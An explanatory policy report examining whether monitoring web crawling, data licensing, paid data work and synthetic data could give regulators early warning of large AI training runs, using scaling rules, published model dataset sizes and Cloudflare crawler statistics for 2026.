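# Monitoring mass data collection as an early warning of large AI training runs

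## What a warning from data collection would have to show

The developer of a large AI model has to gather data before training can start. Developers copy web pages in bulk, keep what their users type, buy archives from publishers, pay people to write and grade answers, and generate text with existing models. Much of this leaves traces with outsiders, because web servers log the visits, publishers sign contracts, and workers see the tasks. Monitoring data collection as an early warning would mean watching for such traces to learn in advance that an organisation is preparing to train a large or dangerous model.

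Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, observe that the US government typically heard of advanced new models only after their developers had announced them. An executive order of October 2023 required companies to give notice of the largest planned runs, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. With some months' notice, a regulator could ask questions or demand safety tests while the model was still being planned. But no one appears to have published a complete scheme for getting that notice from data collection. Parts of one can be found in proposals for monitoring AI in general, a small literature on governing training data, and studies, mostly done for other purposes, of crawling, licensing and paid data work.

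### How a training run uses data

A training run is the computation, often weeks or months long, that sets a model's parameters, the internal numbers on which its behaviour depends. To train a language model, a program feeds it a stretch of text and has it predict each next token (the unit of text a language model reads, about four characters of English). The program measures the error in the predictions and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced that error. It repeats this with more text until the planned data runs out. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes.

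Sastry and colleagues divide development into design, training and enhancement. During design, the developer chooses the model's architecture, the dataset, and how many times the model will pass over each item in it. Their training stage is mainly pre-training, which comes first and usually uses the most data. In pre-training, the model learns from a very large general collection, much of it from the internet. Enhancement, now more often called post-training, then shapes the model with smaller, specialised datasets, human feedback or practice tasks. They wrote in early 2024, before the heavy spending on practice tasks, that enhancement typically takes much less computation than pre-training.

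*Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models* (Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur, 2024) divides the supply chain into finer steps. People and organisations produce raw data, aggregators scrape or buy it, and processing teams clean and structure it before pre-training begins. Fine-tuning on smaller datasets comes next, followed by retrieval (in which a finished model looks up outside material while it answers) and evaluation on test data. Aggregation and processing fall between the first visible act of collection and the training run, so the time they take sets the lead time, which is the interval between a signal and the start of the run it points to.

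Some post-training data is collected only after pre-training ends, because human graders cannot compare a model's answers until there is a model to produce them. Signs of such grading may indicate an upcoming release, but they appear too late to warn of the pre-training run.

### Six ways to get data

*Mapping relevant data collection mechanisms for AI training*, an October 2025 paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, sorts the sources of training data into two branches by who supplies them. Price (2025) summarises this taxonomy in the OECD's own words in *Policy Paper*. The first branch covers data that developers take directly from individuals and organisations: what people submit to a chatbot or helpdesk, what the service records while they use it, what a social media company holds from its other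 products and, still rarely, what people donate.

The second branch covers data collected from third parties. Developers license data from publishers, brokers and marketplaces. *OECD Maps Data Collection Mechanisms Driving AI Training* (Werner, 2025) gives OpenAI's agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer and Reddit as examples. Developers also download open datasets that others have curated, and they scrape the web with crawlers, programs that fetch pages automatically and in bulk.

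The OECD groups scraping with open data under non-commercial practices, but the two look very different to a monitor. A crawl requests pages one by one from servers that belong to other people, while the download of an existing dataset is a transfer from one host. Scraping by one organisation can also produce the datasets that others use. *From scraping to ethical sharing*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that large-scale scraping lies behind Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and LAION-5B, a public collection of captioned image links.

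The OECD's summary has no separate category for two other sources of training data, paid human work and synthetic data. Developers pay people to write example answers, solve expert problems or grade a model's output, often through data vendors, which sell datasets, scraping services or human labelling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate of $5 billion for the labelling market in 2023. Synthetic data is training data that a model generates. A developer can produce it with its own model, or can query a competitor's model and train on the answers, which is called distillation. According to Werner, the OECD treats synthetic data as a response to scarcity and a way to reduce privacy risk, rather than as a collection mechanism.

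Developers can get training data from existing datasets, crawling, users, licences, paid human work and model output. They often use several of these sources at once, as the OECD notes, so a fall in one may mean only that a developer has switched to another.

### Four claims that a warning can make

An analyst who sees traffic from an unfamiliar crawler rise tenfold in a month has good evidence only that someone is collecting data. Server logs show this directly, as a vendor's order book would for purchased data. Data collection alone is unremarkable, because search engines, archives, price-comparison services and academics all crawl the web.

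To show that data is being collected for AI training, a monitor would have to establish which organisation is behind the collection and what the data is for. A request for a web page can look the same whether the page will end up in a search index or a training set. Even an AI company may be collecting data for retrieval or evaluation rather than training. Data in a general archive such as Common Crawl may have no settled use when it is collected, because its use depends on who downloads the archive later.

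A third claim is that the run will be large, which even perfect knowledge of the dataset cannot establish. A common rule of thumb estimates a run's FLOP as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By this rule, one pass through ten trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² FLOP for a model with one billion parameters and 1.2 × 10²⁶ for a model with two trillion. The data collection for both runs could be identical, but only the second would have crossed the 10²⁶ operations at which the 2023 executive order required companies to report.

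Hausenloy and colleagues write that data requirements grow roughly linearly with compute, which would make the amount of data collected a fairly precise guide to the size of a training run. The 2022 paper they cite for this, by Hoffmann and colleagues, supports a weaker link. If a developer follows its recommendation to enlarge model and dataset in step, a hundredfold increase in compute calls for only about ten times the data. To show that a run will be large, an analyst also needs some evidence about the planned model or the chips.

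Whether the model will be dangerous is a separate question. The executive order set a threshold a thousand times lower, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, so its drafters evidently thought that the kind of data mattered as well as the amount of computation. Sastry and colleagues call training compute only a high-level proxy for capability, and they count narrow models that are dangerous but need little compute among the problems for any compute-based policy. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that a malicious actor could also fine-tune an existing model on a small specialised dataset. The fourth claim would then be true and the third false, and monitoring only the volume of data would miss the danger.

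The content of a collection can raise suspicion but cannot do much more, because some capabilities, as Hausenloy and colleagues concede, do not clearly trace back to particular training examples. Even tests on finished models are unreliable. *The Closing Window* (2026), a proposal for keeping governments able to restrain advanced AI, describes the modelling of AI threats as nascent and warns that benchmarks often fail to capture important capabilities. Inferring a model's capabilities from data collected before it is trained will be less reliable than testing the finished model.

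These uncertainties multiply. Suppose the analyst, having seen the collection, thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it is for training, an 80 per cent chance that the run will be large if so, and an 80 per cent chance that the model will be dangerous if both hold. The chance that all three are true is then about 51 per cent. These figures only illustrate the arithmetic, and I would call them generous as estimates.

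A public body can still act on the weaker claims if the action is mild, because asking a company what it is doing requires far less proof than stopping it.

### Where the idea comes from

In *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, Whittlestone and Clark (2021) proposed that governments build a permanent capacity to measure AI, much as they measure inflation or road traffic. They use "measurement" to mean gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and "monitoring" to mean doing so continually so that changes stand out. One of their suggested pilot projects would track what share of the key inputs (talent, computing resources and data) different actors control. They also list early warning systems among the uses of measurement and monitoring.

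They said the purpose of tracking inputs was to find out which actors policymakers would need to regulate. That question is more about who holds power than about when a run will start. They also wrote that governments would study what is commercially available and would not seek privileged access to companies' internal information, though a warning from data collection might require such access.

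*Keeping an eye on AI* (2023), written for the UK government by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, again listed data among the inputs worth measuring, alongside software, hardware, compute, knowledge, time and energy. The institute expected such figures to show what resources AI systems require and how ready different countries are. It also suggested that the government ask to be told when leading laboratories begin large training runs. An honest answer would establish that a large run is under way without any inference from data, but it would arrive only as the run begins and would depend on the laboratory's cooperation. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, which the institute cites, withheld the training compute and the construction of the dataset on grounds of competition and safety.

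Hausenloy and colleagues focus on data. They argue that regulators have concentrated on computing power and on tests of trained models, and that both leave gaps. No one can yet reliably monitor what a data centre's chips are doing once it is running, and compute thresholds have to keep falling as algorithms improve. Tests come after training and can miss capabilities. Data governance could influence what a model learns at several points along the supply chain. They add that good public data is finite, that developers could exhaust it between 2026 and 2032 according to estimates, and that this scarcity creates natural points of control. That last argument is weaker to the extent that synthetic data makes up for the shortage.

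Hausenloy and colleagues make five main recommendations, two of which would give a regulator information about a run in preparation. Developers and vendors above a certain threshold would report their pre-training and post-training datasets, and vendors would verify who their customers are. The other three mainly protect the data or control its content: canary tokens (unique strings that producers plant in sensitive documents so that developers can find and exclude them), filtering of harmful material, and better security for datasets. Hausenloy and colleagues do not explain how a regulator would turn reports into a forecast. They do not say how much collection should raise an alarm, and they do not estimate lead times or false alarms. The minimum reporting duties listed in *The Closing Window*, from August 2026, cover capabilities, incidents and hardware stockpiles, but not data.

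### The case for watching something else

Sastry and colleagues think regulators should focus on computing power. They compare training inputs on four properties. Detectability is how readily outsiders can notice large-scale use of an input. Excludability is whether someone can keep others from using it. Quantifiability is how easily people can measure, report and verify the amount. Supply chain concentration is how much a few suppliers dominate its production.

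They rate compute high on all four properties: detectability, excludability, quantifiability and supply chain concentration. They rate data low on detectability and supply chain concentration, and medium on the other two. Algorithms get a low rating for detectability and excludability, and a medium for the other two. Talent, meaning skilled workers, gets a low for quantifiability and a medium for the rest.

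The ratings are judgements, but they have solid reasons behind them. Large runs need thousands of specialised chips in big buildings that use a lot of power, and one company, TSMC, makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Data, by contrast, is intangible. It is rated medium for excludability because its owner can keep it private before publication. After publication, anyone can easily copy and reshare it, even if the original host takes it down. Tokens can be counted, but a count doesn't reveal duplicates or poor quality. The supply of data is not concentrated, since anyone with a website is a potential supplier.

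Hausenloy and colleagues concede most of this, even though they argue for using data to govern AI. They name five properties that make data hard to govern, and most of them also weaken a warning. Data is non-rival, meaning one party's use leaves as much for everyone else, so a large user can't be detected by a shortage. It is often non-excludable, because owners struggle to prevent unauthorised access once it is online. It is replicable without loss, so a developer with a copy of last year's crawl may not need a new one. It is also "obfuscatable", their word for data being easy to acquire and move unseen, by encrypted transfer or on hard drives. The fifth property, vulnerability to attackers who plant malicious material in training sets, matters more for the safety of the model than for a warning.

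They also see two trends that could make monitoring data collection ineffective. Developers can generate synthetic data covertly, and more data-efficient models would need smaller collections, which are easier to hide. In 2024 they judged that synthetic data was not yet a viable replacement for human-generated data.

Work on verifying international agreements points the same way. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, set out ten methods for detecting unauthorised training runs or data centres:

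- A state can use five on its own: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence.
- Three need the other side's permission: inspections of data centres, of chip factories and of AI developers.
- Two need rules on hardware: tracking the location of chips, and chips that report forbidden uses.

None of the ten methods that Wasil and colleagues list relies on data collection. They mention training data as something an agreement might restrict, and even financial intelligence, the method most similar to watching data purchases, tracks spending on hardware. The omission is weaker evidence against monitoring data collection than it seems, because they drew the list from existing literature and informal interviews and say the process was not systematic. They also assume a state that is actively hiding its work, which is harder to detect than a company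 that crawls under its own name. We can conclude from their list that data collection had little place in thinking about verification in 2024, but not that anyone had tried the method and found it inadequate.

The low rating for detectability is the more serious objection, and it is partly right. Data that a developer already holds is hard to detect, because a drive full of text gives no outward sign of its contents. But a warning system would monitor the collection of data, and several methods of collection require an outsider who sees part of it: the owner of the server that a crawler visits, the publisher who signs the licence, or the people who do paid data work. Excludability hardly matters here, since a regulator has to notice the collection and need not prevent it. Monitoring compute also has limits, and Sastry and colleagues admit that finding a data centre does not reveal which models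 its owner trains there. However, a developer that copies an existing dataset, or generates text with its own model, may need no outsider who would recognise that a training run was being prepared. What any monitor of data collection could see is therefore limited by how far a developer can get in training a large model with those two methods alone.

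## How much data a large training run needs, and how early

To spot preparations for a large training run, an analyst needs a rough estimate of how many tokens the run will use, how many of those the developer still has to collect, and how long before the run the developer would collect them. Two approximations give a first answer.

### From computation to tokens

The first is the earlier rule of thumb, C = 6ND, where C is the number of FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. For every token, the training program performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

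The second approximation, D = 20N, goes back to an experiment in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, to find the split between model size and data that gave the lowest prediction error for a fixed amount of computation. They concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, using as much computation as an earlier model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 per cent on a broad multiple-choice exam, against Gopher's 60.0, and did better on most other tests.

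Their formula for the prediction error explains why the ratio stays steady. It is L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, where E is the error no model could avoid and the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. With C fixed, a developer can enlarge the model only by shrinking the dataset, and vice versa. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) repeats the derivation and shows that when α and β are about equal, as the measurements suggest, the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with the budget. If both are about 0.35, a ratio of 20 means that B is about 2.85 times A.

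Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives C = 0.3D², so D is the square root of C/0.3.

- A run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs about 5.8 trillion tokens, for a model with about 290 billion parameters.
- A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion tokens, for a model with about 910 billion parameters. At four bytes a token that is roughly 73 terabytes of text, which would take about a week to arrive over a 1 Gbit/s line.

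These figures rest on a long extrapolation. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would use about 170 times as much computation as Chinchilla's, and Hoffmann and colleagues had only two comparable runs even at Chinchilla's scale. Under one of their three methods, data also grows slightly faster than model size. Because the formula squares the size of the dataset, an analyst who estimates computation from data and misjudges the dataset by a factor of two will misjudge the run by a factor of four.

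### What developers report using

Recent reports on open models, whose finished parameters anyone can download, allow a check. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. *K2-Horizon* (2026), by a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, describes six, three of which are in the table below. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026), in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, describe the training of Apertus, a Swiss public model released in September 2025. The speed and duration they give for tokenising, which cuts text into tokens, imply a dataset of about 15 trillion tokens. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the two approximations.

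| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | FLOP (6ND) | Tokens under the 20:1 rule | Actual tokens as a multiple of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 5.7 trillion | 5.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 trillion | 11 |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 24 billion | 15 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.7 trillion | 5.7 |
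| K2-Horizon 32B | 32 billion | 22 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ | 3.8 trillion | 5.8 |
| K2-Horizon 3.7B | 3.8 billion | 22 trillion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 1.3 trillion | 17 |
| Apertus 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 trillion | 3.3 |

Every model in the table used several times more data than the rule gives. An analyst who applied the rule to the 33 trillion tokens DeepSeek assembled would have expected a run of 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than thirty times the actual figure. Two K2-Horizon models were each trained on 22 trillion tokens from the same corpus, yet one run used more than eight times as much compute as the other.

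Developers exceed the rule mainly because it minimises only the cost of training. A smaller model costs less each time someone uses it, so a developer who expects many users will train a small model on more data than the rule suggests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of Llama 3 8B, which Meta trained on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

Sparse models complicate the comparison because they use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count in 6ND. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. It trained on about 670 tokens per parameter in use, or about 21 per parameter overall, which happens to be close to the old rule. An analyst who knew only the size of the dataset and the total number of parameters therefore couldn't calculate the FLOP.

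Repetition, by contrast, reduces the amount of distinct data a run needs, because D counts every token the program processes, including repeats. With four passes over its data, a run that processes 18 trillion tokens needs only about 4.6 trillion distinct ones. However, Hausenloy and colleagues note that without enough new data a model can overfit, fitting its training examples closely but doing worse on new ones. The 2022 experiments used less than one full pass over their data, so the rule does not cover repetition.

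The number of tokens in a text depends on the tokeniser. *Motif 3* (2026) reports training on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokeniser combines common sequences of several words into single tokens. Any of the other tokenisers in its comparison would split the same text into more than 15 trillion tokens.

Developers often publish the size of their datasets but seldom say where the data came from. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked 41 model releases against 24 disclosure requirements, using a chatbot for the first round of coding and then verifying every entry themselves. Thirty-seven releases met the requirement on data size. Of the 27 that provided the model's parameters but little of the material behind them, only five met the requirement on how the developer acquired its data. Only two of the 41 met the requirement on the computation used for the final run. The audit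 excludes closed models, including the strongest current ones, so its figures don't show what leading American laboratories use for their largest runs.

### Whether a run needs a new crawl

Much of the text that a developer needs is already free to download. Common Crawl publishes a new crawl about once a month. *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, fetched between 7 and 20 August. The extracted text is about 6.4 terabytes compressed. Common Crawl also keeps every earlier crawl available from Amazon's storage service. The whole archive holds more than 300 billion pages collected over 19 years, according to Common Crawl's description, reproduced in beSpacific's *Common Crawl*. Many of those are repeat visits, since two thirds of the pages in the August crawl came from addresses that Common Crawl had fetched before.

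Other organisations have already done much of the cleaning. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data, released *FineWeb*, a 44-terabyte dataset of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. In January 2025 it added eight more snapshots, covering May to December 2024.

A developer therefore needs no new crawl for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP under the rule, because FineWeb alone holds more than two and a half times the required tokens.

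At 10²⁶ FLOP the rule gives 18 trillion tokens, slightly more than FineWeb's original 15 trillion. A developer can close the gap by combining existing collections with synthetic data, as the K2-Horizon team did. The team took web text from Common Crawl, ClueWeb and HPLT, then added public sets of code, mathematics, patents, court opinions and scientific papers, and about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic data, for a total of 22 trillion. It then made 21.6 terabytes of its training data public, which another developer could download in two days over a 1 Gbit/s line.

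The answer is less clear for a developer that departs from the rule as far as DeepSeek did. At 5.8 times the rule's token count, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would process about 106 trillion tokens, far more than any of these cleaned collections contains. Strict cleaning also shrinks the public supply. After the K2 team filtered its web text and removed duplicates across all its sources, it had 6.75 trillion tokens in 7.75 billion documents. A developer short of data could repeat what it has, generate more or collect something new, but only collection from outsiders would give a monitor a clear signal.

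That signal can be roughly estimated for a developer that starts with no data and does all its own crawling. The K2 team's web documents average about 870 tokens. At that length, 5.8 trillion tokens would require at least 6.6 billion pages, and 18 trillion would require 21 billion. Common Crawl fetched 2.14 billion pages in two weeks in August 2026. At that pace, a crawler would need about six weeks for the smaller run and four and a half months for the larger. Both times are minimums because a developer discards many of the pages it fetches.

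Traffic on that scale would be hard to miss, and a regulator that spotted it early could have several months' warning. But few developers would have reason to collect data this way, because they could download an existing archive of it.

### Stockpiles and lead time

A developer that has trained a large model before usually still has the data. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a corpus built on the data for the previous generation, DeepSeek-V3, with further filtering, more multilingual text and more long documents. An outside observer monitoring such a company's data collection can see at most the data it adds.

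The additions may also be unnecessary. By the 20:1 rule, 33 trillion tokens are enough for a run of about 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If DeepSeek had the chips, it could therefore train a model with more than thirty times the computation of V4-Pro without collecting more data. DeepSeek used far more data for V4-Pro than the rule calls for, which made the rule a poor guide to that run. The same surplus would let the company hide a much larger run from anyone who monitored only its data collection.

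Organizations other than AI companies also stockpile data. On 7 March, Purdue University downloaded the extracted text of Common Crawl's January 2026 crawl, 6.5 terabytes from 2.30 billion pages, which it keeps for users of its computing systems (Purdue University, 2026). No one could infer a planned training run from that download, because the people who will use the data may not yet have decided what to do with it.

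Preparation can be short when the data already exists, as it did for the Swiss project. Coles and colleagues write that most of the Apertus pre-training data came from established archives or direct transfers. Their computing centre has a 400 Gbit/s external connection, which could receive 73 terabytes in about 25 minutes if the sender could keep up. Tokenising the full dataset took about 60 node-hours, equivalent to three hours on 20 of the centre's machines. Training the largest model then took about three months. Choosing and filtering the data takes longer than moving it, but a developer does that work on its own computers.

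Outsiders did notice traffic from the project's check for opt-outs, though a monitor would have been looking for the collection of training data. Someone at the centre launched a large crawl to fetch up-to-date robots.txt files, in which websites state what crawlers may and may not take, to see which sites had opted out. The burst of requests set off internet providers' alarms because it looked like an attack meant to overload their networks. A developer that did not care about opt-outs could have used the same archives without causing alarm.

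Developers can also continue collecting data after a run has begun. The largest K2-Horizon model trained in two phases, the second with an updated mix of data, and then on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. If a developer needs some data only for the last weeks of a run, it can collect that data after the run starts, so detecting that collection would give no advance warning of the run.

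The lead time depends mostly on what the developer already has. It could be several months for a newcomer that crawls the web from scratch, or a few days for one that downloads a cleaned dataset. An established company may have done its last large collection years before the run, for a different model.

### Synthetic data and practice tasks

Synthetic data, which is no longer a marginal source, weakens the link further. It makes up nearly half of the K2-Horizon corpus, including reasoning on 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million programming tasks. The team did not check most of this reasoning for correctness, and argues that a solution with a wrong answer still contains thousands of useful tokens. In the team's own evaluations, the resulting models are competitive with other strong open models on coding and on multi-step work with software tools.

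A developer that generates text with a model on its own machines sends no requests to anyone else's servers. (If it distils a competitor's model instead, the competitor can see the queries.) But generating text takes computing power, about two operations per token for each parameter the model uses. Generating 10 trillion tokens with a model that uses 30 billion parameters would therefore take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, more than the 3.7-billion-parameter K2-Horizon model needed for its entire pre-training. As synthetic data replaces collected data, part of the preparation moves from the web to the data centre, where a regulator that monitors computing power has a better chance of detecting it.

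The K2 team's results also suggest why large developers will keep wanting human text. The team predicted that, of three data mixes, the one that had worked best for models of 1.5 billion parameters would do worst at the full scale of 32 billion. Mathematics problems and worked examples helped small models quickly and then gave diminishing returns, while ordinary web text became more useful as the models grew. But the predicted gap between the best and worst mix was only about two points on the benchmark average, so this is modest evidence that larger runs need more web text.

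Reinforcement learning on practice tasks requires a different kind of data. The model attempts a task in an environment, such as a simulated customer conversation or a search engine. A program or another model scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The developer needs tasks, environments and ways to score the results, but hardly any new text. Some developers buy tasks from human experts. The K2 team published code that generates tasks automatically. DeepSeek reports that it needed minimal human annotation for tasks that are hard to score, because its model also learned to grade the results.

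For the largest K2-Horizon model, reinforcement learning took 4.7 days, and a final round of training on worked examples took another 8.6 days. A model can therefore gain new abilities in about two weeks, long after any web crawl that supplied its general knowledge.

Small amounts of carefully chosen data can have similar effects even before post-training. That model's score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 70.7 to 84.9 per cent from the first to the last of its four stages of mid-training (the phase between pre-training and post-training). Those later stages used less than one trillion tokens, under 6 per cent of all the text in its pre-training and mid-training, so an observer who measured collection by volume would have given that data almost no weight.

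### When public text runs out

Hausenloy and colleagues cite a projection, published in 2024, that suitable public text will run out between 2026 and 2032. Evidence from 2026 suggests that supply is tight but not exhausted. DeepSeek still found more than 32 trillion tokens, and Common Crawl's August crawl included 0.7 billion addresses that it had never visited before. At the K2 team's average document length, those new pages would yield about 0.6 trillion tokens before filtering, which is a tenth of what a 10²⁵ run needs under the rule and about 3 per cent of what a 10²⁶ run needs.

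New data collection could be a more informative warning sign when text is scarce. A developer that has used up the free archives has to look for text that is harder to get, such as books, private archives or pages that few crawlers reach. Collecting this text costs money or requires someone's agreement, so a company that does it probably has a use in mind.

If every serious developer is looking for scarce text, the search does little to distinguish a company preparing an exceptional run from one keeping its products up to date. Scarcity also encourages substitutes that outsiders cannot see, including repeated data, synthetic data and practice tasks. On balance, an unusual acquisition by an organisation with no known AI products may become stronger evidence of a large run. A lack of new crawling will become less reassuring, and a regulator should not take it as evidence that no one is preparing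 a large run.

### Small collections that matter for danger

The specialised collections that matter most for some dangers can be tiny compared with the full training set. A billion tokens of technical text about pathogens would fill about four gigabytes and cross a 1 Gbit/s line in roughly half a minute. That is less than one part in 18,000 of the data for a 10²⁶ run, so no method based on traffic volume could pick it out.

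The content of collected data gives only limited warning of a dangerous model, because ordinary developers routinely collect biomedical text. The K2-Horizon corpus includes abstracts and open full-text articles from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research, alongside Wikipedia and patents. Someone downloading the biomedical literature could therefore be training a general-purpose model or a dangerous one. A more specific signal would be a request for material that general developers have no reason to want, such as unpublished laboratory protocols or restricted sequence data on dangerous viruses. Such material usually has a custodian, who can ask who is requesting it and why.

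That custodian's records are worth watching if removing the specialised data leaves a lasting gap in a model's abilities, because anyone who sets out to fill that gap deserves attention. If a model can learn the same things from the open literature, restricting the specialised data achieves little and a request for it means little. In experiments from 2024 that Islam and Zaman cite, Longpre and colleagues found that the age, composition and filtering of pre-training data affect a model's performance, and that some of the effects persist after fine-tuning. This gives some support for a lasting gap, but the experiments concerned general performance and the toxicity of text, so they do not settle the matter for pathogens. Hausenloy and colleagues defend filtering on the grounds that a model cannot easily learn what its data never contained.

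They also point out that someone could get around any restriction on collecting data by generating a specialised dataset with an unregulated model or an early version of a finished one, without asking any custodian for it. Developers usually add safeguards against harmful output after pre-training, so the earlier version may produce text that the finished product would not. The model would need to have already contained much of the relevant knowledge, which makes this route easier for an established developer than for a newcomer.

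## Counting web crawler traffic

How much an observer can learn from a crawler's requests depends on where in the network the observer sits.

### What a crawl looks like from outside

A website's server writes a line in its log for each request. The line usually gives the time, the visitor's IP address (the number that identifies a machine on the internet), the address of the page, the number of bytes sent and a status code for the outcome. It also gives the user-agent string, short text naming the visiting program. According to Cloudflare's *How to detect AI crawlers*, Meta's training crawler sends the name "meta-externalagent" with a link to its documentation. The site's owner can use the log to count requests, distinct pages, repeat visits and bytes. But the owner cannot see what the same crawler takes from other sites, and so cannot tell whether a company is copying only this site or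 the whole web.

Cloudflare, an American network company, sits between visitors and its customers' websites, where it filters out attacks and delivers stored copies of pages. It can read the requests to those sites, including the user-agent string, so it can follow one crawler across all of them. Writing for the company in *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear say that more than 20 per cent of the web is behind its network. Cloudflare publishes summaries on a free dashboard called Radar, mostly as shares rather than numbers of requests. It has the best view of crawler traffic, but it also has a commercial interest in how that traffic is portrayed, because it sells tools for blocking crawlers and charging them.

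Encryption hides the page and the user-agent string from the internet provider that carries the traffic. The provider can still count connections and bytes between two addresses, and it can often read the site's name. The crawler's own provider can observe all of the crawler's traffic, which no website can, but it cannot tell what the data is for.

When the Swiss Apertus project checked websites for opt-outs, internet providers mistook the check for an attack. The robots.txt files it fetched are tiny. If each were two kilobytes, collecting one from all 40.2 million hosts in Common Crawl's August 2026 archive would move about 80 gigabytes, roughly a nine-hundredth of the text for a 10²⁶ FLOP run. The providers were reacting to the number of machines contacted in a short time, even though this step gathered almost no data.

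### Sorting crawlers by what their operators say

According to Cloudflare's *From Googlebot to GPTBot* (2025), Radar counts AI crawler traffic by matching the user-agent strings in incoming requests against crawler names from an open-source list. Cloudflare then assigns each crawler a purpose, based on the operator's disclosures and industry sources. "Training" crawlers collect data for building models, "search" crawlers build an index for answering later questions, and "user action" crawlers fetch a page because a person has just asked about it. Cloudflare labels a crawler "undeclared" if it has no published purpose.

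Counting requests by purpose works well for companies that run a separate crawler for each job. OpenAI uses GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User for live requests, and Anthropic and Meta also separate theirs. Google's main crawler, Googlebot, gathers pages for search and AI at the same time, so Cloudflare Radar now puts it in a "mixed purpose" category with Microsoft's Bingbot. A site can opt out of AI training by blocking Google-Extended in its robots.txt file, but Google-Extended is not a separate crawler, and Googlebot fetches the page either way. Request counts alone are therefore not enough to tell how much Google collects for training. The amount may be large, since Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google can reach about twice as much information as the leading AI companies.

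The label is also accurate only if the operator is honest and the visitor is who it claims to be. TechnologyChecker's *AI Adoption Trends Q3 2026* (2026), from a firm that tracks the software behind websites, describes the Radar figures as covering only bots that Cloudflare has verified by IP address. Cloudflare's note instead describes matching bots by name, which would also count impostors. Crawlers that give no name, or a browser's name, do not appear in the series.

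### Radar's figures for 2026

In Cloudflare's most recent statement of its own, Weiss and colleagues report that training made up 52 per cent of crawler requests in June 2026, up from 22 per cent in spring 2025. Monthly figures have to come from people who query Radar's public interface. Elbeyoglu, who runs SEOmator, a company that sells search-optimisation tools, compiled them up to September in *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026) and added October in *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (2026). The figures below are percentages of all AI-bot requests, including Googlebot's. They come from his two reports, except for the February breakdown by purpose and the mixed and search figures for June, which come from TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026).

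| 2026 | Training | Mixed purpose | Search | GPTBot | ClaudeBot | Bytespider |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 43.9 | 50.9 | 2.6 | 12.6 | 11.8 | 3.5 |
| February | 46.2 | 47.8 | 3.4 | 12.7 | 10.5 | 3.3 |
| June | 52.6 | 39.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 19.8 | 7.6 |
| July | 50.7 | 39.9 | 5.6 | 9.7 | 16.5 | 5.3 |
| August | 48.2 | 37.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 | 11.9 | 3.7 |
| September | 44.0 | 40.5 | 10.6 | 6.2 | 12.0 | 3.3 |
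| October | 43.6 | 39.3 | 11.6 | 5.5 | 12.6 | 3.7 |

The share of crawling done for training rose until June and was back at its January level by September. Search crawling quadrupled over the same nine months. OpenAI accounts for part of the shift, as the share of its AI-bot requests made by its search and live-request programs rose from 19 per cent in January to 51 per cent in October.

Cloudflare also revises its historical figures. TechnologyChecker queried Radar three times for the same 28 days, ending on 22 June 2026, and got a training share of 52.3 per cent, then 45.9, then 51.2, because Cloudflare had moved crawlers between categories. In August 2026 the company retired a category for AI assistants, and the category for AI crawlers appeared to jump from 18.8 to 25.0 per cent of bot traffic. Anthropic entered Radar's ranking of bot operators in third place in June, when Cloudflare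 expanded its list of bots. An automatic alarm would have reported the last two changes as large surges, although they were partly or wholly due to relabelling. Detecting a real surge requires raw counts under fixed definitions, or at least downloading the whole series again each time.

### One crawler, several percentages

In mid-2025, Cloudflare's blog gave two different but correct figures for GPTBot's share of crawler traffic, 30 per cent and 11.7 per cent. The first is for May and counts only crawlers that advertise themselves as AI-related. The second, from Cloudflare's *The crawl-to-click gap* (2025), is for July and also counts search crawlers, of which Googlebot is by far the largest. The same two posts also give GPTBot's share of AI-related crawler traffic in July and its share of combined AI and search crawler traffic in May.

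| Requests counted | GPTBot, May 2025 | GPTBot, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-only crawlers | 30% | 28.1% |
| AI and search crawlers | 7.7% | 11.7% |

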